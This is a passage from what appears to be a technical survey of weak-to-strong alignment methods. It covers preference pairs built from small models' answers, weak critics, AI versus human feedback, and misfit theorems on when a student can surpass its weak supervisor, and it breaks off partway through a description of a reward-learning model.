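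Calling the supervisors "weak" also needs some qualification. Each 3B supervisor learned its preferences from an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which ranked five of the supervisor's answers to every prompt. After DPO, the Llama supervisor scored 31.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and 29.3 on Arena-Hard, higher than its 8B student scored on either benchmark before training. The experiment also has no strong ceiling, meaning a 7B or 8B student trained directly on the reward model's rankings, so it cannot show how much performance a developer loses by passing those rankings through a 3B model first.

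ConG addresses transfer between model families, which WSPO left open. On AlpacaEval 2, the Qwen student scored 42.1 with a Llama supervisor, close to its 43.0 with a Qwen supervisor. The Llama student scored 39.2 with a Qwen supervisor, slightly above its 38.3 with a Llama supervisor. Since the student learns from finished text, the two models don't need to have anything in common. The altered WSPO did about as badly across families as within them, with 18.4 for Qwen and 17.6 for Llama, so these tests don't suggest that a mismatch between families caused its poor results.

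### Applying the shift to the student's own answers

WSPO measures the weak model's shift on a fixed set of answers, many of which the student would never write. Several methods from 2026 measure it on the student's own answers instead. Each token's reward is the log ratio of its probability under the small model after training to its probability before training. Most of this work concerns maths and code, where the small model was trained using automatic checks of whether answers were correct, so it provides evidence about the transfer but not about preferences.

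Feng and colleagues used a 1.5B reasoning model as the teacher. Reinforcement learning had raised its score on the AIME 2024 maths competition from 28.5 to 51.3 per cent. A 7B student started above the teacher, at 56.7. Training it to match the teacher's output directly lowered its score to about 50, while training it on the change that reinforcement learning had made to the teacher's probabilities raised it to 63.1. The second method also raised a 4B student from 72.5 to 77.6. The competition has only 30 problems, so these gains amount to about two problems for the first student and one or two for the second, though both also improved on the 2025 edition.

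This comparison is the clearest evidence that the change in a weak model can be worth more than the model. An identity in Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy OPD*, accounts for it. Ordinary distillation rewards the student $\pi_\theta$ by $\log(\pi_w^+/\pi_\theta)$, and this splits into three parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi_w^+}{\pi_\theta}=\log\frac{\pi_w^+}{\pi_w}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_s}+\log\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_s}.$$

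The first part is what the weak model learned, and the second keeps the student near its starting point. The third is the difference between the two models before either had further training. It pulls the student towards the small model's original behaviour, even if the small model has learned nothing. Dropping it leaves essentially the objective that WSPO starts from. In transfers from a 1.7B to an 8B Qwen3 model, Fu and colleagues found that dropping it beat ordinary distillation by 8.3 points on maths and 3.4 on code. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) follows the same reasoning and applies the difference between two weak models to the student's own base model.

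These experiments also indicate that a weak model's shift can help without strong amplification. Because the right penalty cannot be known in advance, Feng and colleagues adjust it during training. They raise it by 1 per cent when the shift is positive on average for the tokens the student is considering, and lower it by 1 per cent when the shift is negative, within limits of 0.5 and 2.5. In WSPO's terms, the student's target then lies between 0.4 and 2 times the weak model's shift, far below the tenfold target of $\gamma=0.1$. The students still improved, including those that were already ahead of the teacher.

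Combining shifts is less straightforward. When Fu and colleagues transferred several skills into one student together, maths and code improved, but instruction following was worse than when they transferred it alone. A developer who combines a helpfulness shift with a harmlessness shift might see the same interference.

Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*. A weak model's shift contains only the improvements the weak model could make, so training a stronger student to reproduce the shift may limit the student to those improvements, even after the weak model's original tendencies are removed. Feng and colleagues' students did surpass their teacher, but they might have gained more without this limit, so the result doesn't refute the objection.

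Park and colleagues' remedy gives the weak model a smaller role. The student learns by reinforcement learning from automatic checks on its answers, and the weak model's shift supplies only a direction. The method enlarges the component of the student's own update along that direction. If the update is $(3, 4)$, the direction is $(1, 0)$ and the enlargement is twofold, the student moves by $(6, 4)$. If the update is $(-3, 4)$, the student moves by $(-6, 4)$, which takes it faster against the weak model's direction. An update of zero stays at zero, so the weak model can't change the points at which learning stops. Students reached their teachers' level with 33 to 67 per cent fewer updates than with reinforcement learning alone, and then surpassed that level.

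This works because a program can check whether a maths answer is right, and the results can be used to teach the student when to depart from the weak model. No such program exists for most preferences. A student learning to be helpful or harmless from a small model's change in probabilities has no other source of feedback unless the developer adds judgments from people or a stronger model.

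## Preference pairs built from weak models' answers, compared with strong-model feedback

Weak models can both judge the answers in a preference pair and write them. In 2025, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer a 3-billion-parameter model's answers to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They marked the 3-billion-parameter model's answer as chosen every time, without having anyone judge the answers. On 11 benchmarks, the trained model matched one trained on answers that much larger models wrote and GPT-4o scored.

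A strong model can improve preference data by judging answers more accurately or by writing better answers for the pairs. Many recipes use strong models for both, so a good result doesn't show which one mattered.

### The delta learning hypothesis

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, even if neither is better than what it already writes. Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, by whatever standard the developer cares about. The hypothesis is that for some natural preference pairs, with $\mu(x,y_w)>\mu(x,y_l)$, preference training lifts the model above the quality of the chosen answer $y_w$, even though $y_w$ is no better than the model's own answer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on $y_w$ would therefore do harm or at best nothing.

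To look for such pairs, Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. SFT on the chosen answers lowered the 8B model's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. The 3B model's average fell from 57.8 to 54.0 with SFT and rose to 59.0 with DPO. The judge in this test was GPT-4, a stronger model than those that wrote the answers.

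A toy experiment shows more clearly what the student learns. The researchers defined quality as the number of bold section headings in an answer, which they could set exactly.

| Training of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |

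SFT pulled the model towards three headings, fewer than it already wrote. DPO taught it that more headings are better, and it eventually turned nearly every word into a heading. The experiment supports the hypothesis, but it also shows a risk of overshooting, because preference pairs give the model a direction to move in without indicating when to stop.

In a more realistic test, DPO trained the 8B Llama model to prefer its own answers to the 3B Llama model's on 50,000 prompts. The 8B model had written all the chosen answers, so none was better than what it could already produce. Its average score across eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, with gains on seven of them. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the preferences reversed lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain could be noise on its own, but the 1.1-point difference between the two preference orderings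 is less likely to be.

### Matching a recipe built on GPT-4o

The large-scale comparison used Tülu 3, an open recipe for turning a base model into a chat model. For its preference data, large models such as Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct answer about 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scores the answers. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt becomes the chosen answer, and a lower-scoring one becomes the rejected answer. The GPT-4o scores alone cost about $10,000.

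Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but replaced the answers and the judge. One small model wrote all the chosen answers, and the next smaller model in its family wrote all the rejected ones. When a 3B model wrote the chosen answers, generating the data took about 6 per cent of the original computation. GPT-4o later rated these chosen answers 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 for those in the Tülu 3 data.

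| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Student's average | Student on GSM8K | Student on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 | 76.0 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 79.8 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 81.5 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 83.4 | 36.1 |
| Tülu 3 | Several large models | 63.0 | 84.2 | 32.8 |

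The best weak dataset's lead of 0.4 over Tülu 3 comes almost entirely from AlpacaEval 2. On the other ten benchmarks, both students average 66.1. The recipe also worked on another starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT. Its score rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with weak pairs, and to 54.8 with the preference data its developers had built from strong models.

Qwen 2.5 3B is "weak" only in a qualified sense. Its average was about the same as the student's before training, but it scored 63.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the student scored 31.2. The student's rise to 42.6 on MATH could therefore be ordinary learning from a better model. The 1.5B model gives a cleaner test on GSM8K, where it scored 66.2, almost ten points below the student. Its answers still helped the student improve by 3.8 points.

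Model size is also a poor guide to qualities that don't reliably improve with it, such as safety. On six safety tests, the student's average fell from 93.2 to 85.5 after training on the best weak dataset, and to 87.3 after training on the Tülu 3 data. Most of the loss was in resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Geng and colleagues point out that Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, so preferring its answers may have taught the student to be less resistant. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B (80.5 to 74.4), yet the Llama pairs also lowered the student's resistance, from 90.1 to 82.0. The researchers suspect that the Tülu 3 prompts, which all these datasets share, rarely lead to answers that differ usefully in safety.

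### When the difference stops helping

To find out how large a difference in answer quality the student needs, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o gave 10,000 answers from each model a score out of 5. The student improved more as the gap between the two models' average scores grew, but the results levelled off once the gap reached about 0.55. The Tülu 3 data and the best weak dataset both have larger gaps than this, which helps explain why they perform alike.

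The quality of the chosen answers mattered in a similar way. Answers from the 1.5B model, which is much weaker than the student, helped less than the size of the gap would predict. Once the chosen answers were about as good as the student's own, making them better added little. DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model outperformed SFT on answers from the 72B model. However, the student had already been through SFT on human and GPT-4o answers, so more SFT may have helped little.

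Two datasets made the student worse, one pairing the 72B model's answers with the 32B model's and the other pairing them with the 14B model's. During training, the student's probabilities for both the chosen and the rejected answers fell, which DPO allows. The researchers conjecture that when both answers are much better than the student's own, the student is then learning to avoid good answers. They leave open what, apart from its size, makes a difference between answers useful.

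In the best weak dataset, the 3B model sometimes solved a maths problem that the 1.5B model got wrong, gave more detail, or worked through its reasoning where the smaller model gave only an answer. Very weak models produce junk. Qwen 0.5B's answers averaged 1,318 tokens, compared with 777 for the 1.5B model's, and the researchers suspect that it sometimes repeated itself until it hit the length limit. A student that would never write such text can't benefit from learning to avoid it, which may be one reason very large gaps bring no further gains.

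### What the logistic-regression analysis proves

Geng and colleagues also prove, in a much simpler setting, that learning from two weak teachers can work. Data points $x$ come from a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, and the correct label is 1 if $\langle\theta^*,x\rangle\ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. Each model assigns labels by the same rule, with its own direction $\theta$ in place of $\theta^*$. Its error rate is the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$ divided by $\pi$, so a higher cosine $\alpha$ of that angle means a lower error rate. The student has cosine $\alpha_0$, and the two teachers have $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$, with $\alpha_c>\alpha_r$.

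The student learns to prefer the better teacher's label $y_c$ to the worse teacher's label $y_r$. Its update on one example is proportional to $(y_c-y_r)x$. If the teachers agree, nothing happens. If they disagree, the student moves towards the better teacher's label, whether or not that label is correct. Averaged over the data, the student moves in the direction

$$v=\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}.$$

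The component of $v$ along the correct direction $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$. This is positive however bad the two teachers are, because the worse teacher's alignment is subtracted from the better one's. The rest of $v$ consists of the teachers' errors. Let $e_0$ and $e_v$ be the parts of the student's direction, scaled to length 1, and of $v$ that are perpendicular to $\theta^*$. The theorem requires that

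$$\kappa=(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\langle e_0,e_v\rangle>0.$$

The first term is the useful signal, which shrinks as the student improves. The second measures the damage when the difference between the teachers reinforces the student's errors. If $\kappa$ is positive, the dimension is large enough, and training uses a suitable step size and stops at the right time, the student's cosine rises by an amount of order $\kappa^2$ with high probability. A corollary covers teachers drawn at random with given accuracies. In high dimensions, their random errors are almost perpendicular to the student's, so most pairs of teachers satisfy the condition on $\kappa$.

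If the student is 80 per cent accurate and the teachers are 70 and 60 per cent accurate, their cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, and the first term is about 0.096. In 2,000 dimensions, the second term typically has a magnitude of about 0.013. Geng and colleagues calculate that above 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 per cent of such pairs of teachers can improve the student.

However, the improvement is tiny. If the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's, the geometry implies that stopping training at the best point raises the student's accuracy only from 80 to about 80.2 per cent. With far too much training, the student would end up pointing along $v$ itself, which is only about 57 per cent accurate. The theorem explains how two teachers worse than the student can improve it, but not why an 8B language model gained six points. Its simplified loss also has a gradient of constant size,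 whereas DPO's gradient on a pair shrinks once the student ranks it correctly by a wide margin.

The corollary also doesn't cover the experiment in which Llama learned to prefer its own answers. There the better teacher is the student itself, so the condition becomes $\alpha_0\cos(\theta_0,\theta_r)>\alpha_r$. With the accuracies above, the weaker model's cosine with the student would have to exceed 0.73, but unrelated errors would give only 0.48. So the method should work only if the weaker model shares many of the student's mistakes. This is plausible for two models from the same family, but random teachers would fail.

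### Teachers and students that exchange answers

Geng and colleagues built each set of pairs once. In *MACPO*, Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2024) rebuilt theirs after every round of training so the answers could improve along with the models. They used three weak teachers of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Mistral and Llama 3) and one strong student, Llama 2 70B.

The teachers first learn by SFT from good answers to half of the prompts in a dataset, then answer the other half. The student learns by SFT from the answers they wrote. Lyu and colleagues also train a bad version of every model. The teachers' bad versions learn from answers labelled as bad, and the student's bad version learns from what those models write. The bad versions then stay fixed, while the good ones train on new pairs in each round:

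- For the student, the chosen answer comes from a weak teacher and the rejected one from the student's own bad version. With several teachers, the method uses the answer with the lowest perplexity under the student, meaning the one whose tokens the student finds most predictable.
- For each teacher, the chosen answer comes from the student and the rejected one from that teacher's own bad version.

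All the models train with DPO plus an SFT term on the chosen answers. The idea is that a model can learn something new from another model's good answers, and that its own bad answers are mistakes it might actually make.

A separate reward model scored the students' answers to helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. The student averaged 49.4 after SFT on the weak teachers' answers, and 59.5, 67.4 and 67.9 after one, two and three rounds of MACPO. The best alternative was self-rewarding, in which a model scores its own answers and trains on the results. It peaked at 56.6 in its second round and then declined. On helpfulness prompts, human judges preferred MACPO's answers in 80 per cent of comparisons and self-rewarding's in 11 per cent. On harmlessness prompts, they preferred MACPO's in 66 per cent and self-rewarding's in 19 per cent.

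The ablations suggest that exchanging answers helps the student. When the student's chosen answers came from the student itself instead of the teachers, its scores fell from the second round on. Freezing the teachers after their initial training also lowered the student's scores. With one teacher, the student got worse after the second round, while with three it kept improving through the third round. The teachers benefited too, and eventually outscored the 70B students trained by the competing methods.

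Replacing the student's own bad answers with the teachers' bad answers also caused a large drop in performance. This is hard to reconcile with Geng and colleagues' results, in which the student wrote neither answer in each pair and still improved substantially. Their student had already been through extensive instruction tuning, while Lyu and colleagues' student had learned only from weak teachers and so may have had a greater need to be trained on its own mistakes. Neither study tests this explanation.

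The simpler weak-to-strong methods in the comparison trained only on the teachers' good answers, while MACPO's bad versions drew on human labels of bad behaviour. Some of MACPO's lead may therefore come from having rejected answers at all. A student trained once with DPO on the same kind of pairs would be a fairer baseline. The main comparison also has no strong ceiling, so it doesn't show how much of the gap to human supervision MACPO closed.

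### Weak critics over successive epochs

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, give the weak model a smaller job. It doesn't write a competing answer or pick a winner, but comments on the strong model's answer, for instance by pointing out a missing condition. Their training method, on-policy critique distillation (OPCD), repeats these steps in every epoch:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each prompt.
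2. The weak model criticises each answer.
3. The strong model revises each answer in response to the critique.
4. The method keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful.
5. The strong model trains to behave, without the critique, as it does when it can see the critique.

For the last step, let $y$ be the original answer and $f$ the critique. At each token $t$, the method minimises

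$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big),$$

treating the second distribution as fixed. If a critique warns that an answer must stay under 100 words, for example, the model that sees it will give more probability to wrapping up early. Training moves the model that doesn't see it in the same direction. The critiques are fresh in each epoch because they respond to the model's latest answers.

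On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, the researchers used the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini to criticise the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. Phi-4's average accuracy over eight answers per prompt rose from 61.6 to 68.1 per cent in the first eight training steps. It fell to 64.8 per cent early in the second epoch and recovered to 68.7 near the end. The second epoch therefore raised the peak by less than a percentage point.

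The gains were less stable on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with a 1.7B Qwen3 model criticising a 4B one. Average accuracy rose from 38.2 to 42.7 per cent in the sixth epoch, then fell to 39.3 by the tenth. The share of questions with at least one correct answer in eight tries peaked at 76.9 per cent in the tenth epoch. The paper's summary of the gains combines this peak with the 42.7 per cent from the sixth epoch, although no single version of the model achieved both. The test set has only 121 questions. Without correct answers, a developer also couldn't tell which epoch was best.

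The method also uses correct answers during training to discard bad critiques, which limits its use for preferences. The training results cover only OPCD, so they don't show what a stronger critic would have added or what the strong model could have learned from its own revisions without one.

A test without any training suggests that the second question matters. With 16 attempts at each IFEval prompt, Phi-4 got at least one right on 77.8 per cent of prompts by itself and on 90.8 per cent when it revised its answers after weak critiques. The researchers then gave it a critique selected, where possible, because it had turned a correct answer into an incorrect one. Phi-4 still scored 88.0 per cent, so much of the gain may come from answering a second time. On the hardest GPQA questions, the gain depended on the quality of the critique. Phi-4 scored 83.8 per cent alone, 90.4 per cent with ordinary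 critiques and 83.3 per cent with the bad one.

### Better judges or better answers

The best way to isolate the judge's effect is to keep the prompts and answers the same and change only the labels. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google compared AI and human feedback this way in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback). The judge was the largest PaLM 2 model and the student was the smallest. The researchers prompted the judge to compare each pair of answers in both orders, and averaged its two probabilities to get the label. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on human labels for the same dataset, then used each to train a copy of the student.

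Human evaluators preferred the student trained on AI feedback to the SFT model in 71 per cent of comparisons on summaries and 63 per cent on helpful dialogue. For the student trained on human feedback, the figures were 73 and 64 per cent. When evaluators compared the two students directly, neither was significantly better. On harmlessness, evaluators rated 88 per cent of answers from the student trained on AI feedback as harmless, compared with 76 per cent from the student trained on human feedback and 64 per cent from the SFT model. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

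They also replaced the large judge with an instruction-tuned model of the student's own size. The larger judge agreed with people on 78.0 per cent of summary pairs and the small one on 62.7 per cent. The small judge's student still beat the SFT model 68 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the larger judge's student ($p=0.07$ for the difference). So a 15-point drop in agreement with people lowered the win rate by only about 3 points, if at all. Averaging the judge's probabilities over both answer orders may have helped, because a judge whose preference flips when the answers swap places produces a label near 0.5, which has little effect on training.

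How the researchers used the small judge seems to have mattered at least as much as its size. The student beat the SFT model 74 per cent of the time when the judge scored its answers directly during reinforcement learning, without a separate reward model. In direct comparisons, this student also beat one trained with a reward model built from the small judge's labels 60 per cent of the time.

In a newer test, Geng and colleagues kept the answers in their best weak dataset fixed, had GPT-4o relabel the pairs, and trained the student again. The original labels always marked the larger model's answer as better. GPT-4o's labels matched them on 80.5 per cent of pairs and reversed the other fifth or so. The student averaged 62.9 with GPT-4o's labels and 63.4 with the original ones. GPT-4o's labels led to a higher score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods (62.4 against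 57.7). They led to a lower score on AlpacaEval 2, probably because the student learned to write longer answers, which that benchmark's length correction penalises.

In Afzali and colleagues' results on UltraFeedback, students trained on the small supervisor's unweighted labels beat students trained on GPT-4's labels in four of six comparisons. With confidence weighting, they won all six, by about 3 points on average. These comparisons rest on single runs. They also can't show that a weak model has better judgement than GPT-4, because the small supervisor had learned GPT-4's preferences. They show only that a developer can pass those preferences on cheaply.

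Changing the answers made a larger difference. When Geng and colleagues kept the size rule but replaced Qwen 1.5B and 0.5B with Qwen 3B and 1.5B, the student's average rose from 59.3 to 63.4. No better judge was involved, but the quality of the chosen answer and the gap between the two answers both changed, so their effects can't be separated. In the same experiments, far better answers from the Tülu 3 models brought no further gain.

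The size rule works only because it is usually right when one model is clearly better than the other. If the same model writes both answers, the developer needs a judge, and the judge's accuracy matters more. Lee and colleagues trained two students on AI labels that differed only in how well they agreed with people, and the student with the more accurate labels had a significantly higher win rate. They caution that one pair of students isn't conclusive evidence. In their experiments, adding human labels to the AI ones did no better than using human labels alone. Liu and colleagues cite theoretical work from 2026 that gives guarantees for recovering human preferences by combining many biased AI labels with a few good human ones.

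A judge can also affect which answers end up in the pairs. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025), a model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a judge ran a knockout tournament to find the two best and two worst for DPO. The student scored higher on AlignBench, a benchmark of Chinese-language prompts, when the judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained specifically for judging than when it was GPT-4o. The smaller judge may have ranked the answers more accurately, or it may have picked answers that were further apart in quality. Having each judge relabel the pairs the other selected would help distinguish these explanations.

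## Theory of when a student can surpass its supervisor

Training on weak labels rewards a student for agreeing with its supervisor, even when the supervisor is wrong. A model capable enough to predict the supervisor's mistakes could lower its training loss by copying them, and would then be no better than the supervisor. Burns and colleagues hoped strong models would avoid this because such models already know most of what they need, so weak labels only have to bring that knowledge out.

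This doesn't explain why the student would use its own knowledge instead of copying the supervisor. The student can surpass the supervisor only if the supervisor's mistakes are harder to learn than its correct judgements. The mistakes might be random, with no pattern to learn, or follow a pattern that the student can't represent. The student might also be able to learn the pattern but start out with a strong bias towards the right answers. Researchers have analysed all of these cases, mostly in settings much simpler than a language model trained on preference pairs.

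### Random errors and errors with a pattern

Give a label the value +1 if it favours answer A and −1 if it favours answer B, and let $m$ be the average human label for some kind of pair. Now flip a share $e$ of the labels at random, regardless of what the answers contain. The average becomes

$$(1-e)\,m+e\,(-m)=(1-2e)\,m.$$

Random label errors at rate $e$ multiply the signal by $1-2e$. In Tao and Li's main experiment, the weak labels agreed with human labels on 60.6 per cent of pairs. If the disagreements had been random, $e$ would be 0.394 and the signal would shrink to about 21 per cent of its original size.

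The random flips hardly change the noise in each label, and the standard error of an average falls with the square root of the number of labels. Restoring the original precision therefore takes $1/0.212^2$, or about 22, times as many pairs. If people prefer the answer with a worked example 55 per cent of the time, the average label is 0.10, and about 400 pairs put it two standard errors above zero. After the flips, the average is only 0.021, and the same confidence takes about 8,900 pairs.

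As long as $e$ is below 0.5, random flips don't reverse any preference on average. With unlimited data, the student would rank every pair as it would with the original labels, but by smaller margins. An answer that people prefer 88 per cent of the time would win only 58 per cent of the flipped labels, so its lead in Bradley–Terry reward would fall from 2 to about 0.33. Someone who knew $e$ could correct for this, as robust DPO tries to do with an assumed error rate.

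The factor of 22 also depends on the human labels being correct. If people make random errors too, independently of the supervisor's, then the supervisor is more accurate than its agreement with them suggests. Suppose people pick the better answer 75 per cent of the time, so their own factor is 0.5. The two factors multiply to give 0.212, so the supervisor's must be 0.424, and it picks the better answer 71 per cent of the time. Training on weak labels would then take only about 1.4 times as many pairs as training on human labels.

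Real supervisors don't err at random, and OPT-125M's errors did less harm than random flips, apparently because they fell mostly on close calls. The calculation can account for this by letting the error rate $e(x)$ vary from pair to pair, which leaves a signal of $(1-2e(x))\,m(x)$. Where people are evenly split, $m(x)$ is zero, so a flipped label does no harm.

Errors with a pattern can be much worse than random ones. If people prefer the longer answer in 60.6 per cent of pairs, a supervisor that always picks the longer answer agrees with them as often as OPT-125M does. But a student that learns this rule will still be right on only 60.6 per cent of pairs after a million examples, because more data only teaches it the same wrong rule more precisely.

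### The misfit theorem

A student can't copy its supervisor's preference for longer responses if it can't represent length. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this idea into a theorem about models that predict numerical scores.

Let $t$ be the function that gives the correct score for every input, $w$ the supervisor's function and $s$ the student's. Write $\|f-g\|^2$ for the average squared difference between two functions' scores. The student picks $s$ from a set of functions $F$ by making $\|s-w\|^2$ as small as possible. The theorem assumes that $F$ contains $t$, so the student could represent the correct scores if it had them. It also assumes that $F$ is convex, which means that a weighted average of any two functions in $F$ is also in $F$. Then

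$$\|s-t\|^2\;\le\;\|w-t\|^2-\|s-w\|^2.$$

The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the squared distance between them. Charikar and colleagues call this distance the misfit.

To prove it, start at the student's function and move a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the correct one, to $s+\lambda(t-s)$. Convexity guarantees that this point is in $F$. Since $s$ is the closest function in $F$ to $w$, the new point can't be closer, so

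$$\|s+\lambda(t-s)-w\|^2\ge\|s-w\|^2.$$

Expanding the left side and cancelling $\|s-w\|^2$ leaves

$$2\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[(t-s)(s-w)]+\lambda^2\|t-s\|^2\ge0.$$

Divide by $\lambda$ and let it shrink to zero. The second term vanishes, so $\mathbb{E}[(t-s)(s-w)]\ge0$. Finally, write the supervisor's error as the sum of two steps, from $t$ to $s$ and from $s$ to $w$:

$$\|t-w\|^2=\|t-s\|^2+\|s-w\|^2+2\,\mathbb{E}[(t-s)(s-w)].$$

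The last term is at least zero, and dropping it gives the theorem.

Suppose, for example, that answers are good ($q=1$) or poor ($q=-1$) and long ($l=1$) or short ($l=-1$), with all four combinations equally common. The correct score is $q$, but the supervisor gives $0.6q+0.8l$. The supervisor's average squared error is $0.4^2+0.8^2=0.80$, and it ranks a long poor answer (0.2) above a short good one (−0.2). A student that can represent only multiples of $q$ fits these scores best with $0.6q$. Its error is 0.16 and its misfit with the supervisor is 0.64, which sum to 0.80, as the theorem requires. The student ranks every good answer above every poor one. The strong ceiling would have no error, so the student has recovered 80 per cent of the performance gap, measured by squared error.

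If the student can also represent length, its best fit is the supervisor's function, so the misfit and the gain are both zero. A more capable student does worse in this example because it can learn the supervisor's mistake.

Charikar and colleagues tested the relationship with small neural networks on artificial data and with models that predict properties of molecules, such as solubility. They trained only a final linear layer, and the student's gain was close to the misfit in both cases. They also tried using the theorem to choose among eight supervisors, by training a student under each and picking the student for which the supervisor's error minus the misfit was smallest. This rule picked the best student on two of the three molecular datasets. On the third, the chosen student had an error of 5.00, while the best had 3.84. The rule requires an estimate of the supervisor's true error,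 so a developer would still need some correct labels.

A large misfit can accompany either a gain or a loss in accuracy. When the researchers made the better model the supervisor and the worse one the student, the misfit matched the amount of accuracy the student lost, because the student was differing from labels that were nearly correct. Without correct labels, a developer can measure the misfit but can't tell whether the student gained or lost accuracy.

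### Where neural reward models break the assumptions

Convexity holds if the developer freezes the student's network and trains only a linear output layer. But reward-model training usually updates the whole network, and a network of the same size generally can't reproduce the average of two networks' outputs. Charikar and colleagues found that the gain still followed the misfit when they broke convexity by adding a simple nonlinear function after the linear layer. This is encouraging, but adding that function is a much smaller change than training billions of parameters.

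Training the whole network causes a more serious problem. A large network can probably fit a small supervisor's scores almost exactly, given enough training. The misfit would then be close to zero, and the theorem would guarantee almost no improvement.

The student also probably cannot represent the correct reward exactly, especially when people disagree about which answer is better. A second theorem allows for this and for a limited number of labels. If the student's best possible function misses the target by $\varepsilon$, the bound worsens by a term of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For example, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 adds 0.1, ignoring constants. The terms for limited data shrink only with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving these terms takes 16 times as many labels.

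Preference labels are also choices between answers, whereas the theorem concerns squared error on scores. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, narrowed this gap by extending the proof to Bregman divergences, a family of measures that includes squared error and KL divergence. If $t$, $w$ and $s$ are now probabilities, and $\mathrm{CE}(s,t)$ is the cross-entropy of the prediction $s$ against the target $t$, the result is

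$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CE}(s,t)]\le\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CE}(w,t)]-\mathbb{E}[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(s\,\|\,w)].$$

The student has to minimise $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(s\,\|\,w)$, the reverse of the usual training objective. This gives some theoretical support for the reverse losses that worked well in tests on GPT-2 reward models.

The set of functions still has to be convex, and ordinary logistic classifiers don't form a convex set. If one classifier switches from no to yes at $-1$ and another at $+1$, their average has a plateau at 50 per cent in between, which no single logistic classifier can produce. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of $k$ classifiers on top of the student's frozen network. This adds to the bound an error term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{k}$.

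They tested the method with 100 classifiers, using GPT-2 to supervise three larger GPT-2 models on four language datasets. Every student had a lower test loss than its supervisor, and the larger students disagreed with it more and performed better. However, the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, although the theorem implies that the gain should be at least as large, apart from the error term. They attribute much of this discrepancy to the students' inability to represent the correct labels. When they measured error against the best student's predictions instead, gain and misfit matched more closely.

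They left out HH-RLHF, the preference dataset in the collection they drew from, because earlier results on it were so noisy that no model seemed to do better than guessing. The extension to choices has therefore still not been tested on preference data.

Other extensions still depend on convexity in some way. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adapts the original proof to KL divergence and still assumes convexity. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) derives a more general comparison with an extra term, and recovers the original theorem when convexity guarantees that this term can't reduce the student's gain over its supervisor.

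### How training on weak rewards brings out a feature

The misfit theorem takes the student's internal representation as given. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied how training changes it, using a simplified version of reward-model learning. They represent a prompt and its answer as a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, and the correct reward as a sum over $K$ tasks:

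$$r^*(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k^*(\theta_k^\top x).$$

Each task's reward depends only on the position of $x$ along one direction, $\theta_k$. One task might be a particular standard of good behaviour, and the others might be broader abilities from pretraining.

The student is a network with two layers and a separate group of neurons for each task. Pretraining has given it a rough idea of where each direction lies. For every task, it knows a subspace of $s$ dimensions that contains $\theta_k$, but not $\theta_k$ itself. In the paper's experiment, $d$ is 1,024 and $s$ is 128. The supervisor is a small network that specialises in one target task, and all its neurons point almost exactly in the right direction. Each training step then works as follows:

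1. The student produces an input, which nearly always lies in the target task's subspace.
2. The supervisor scores it.
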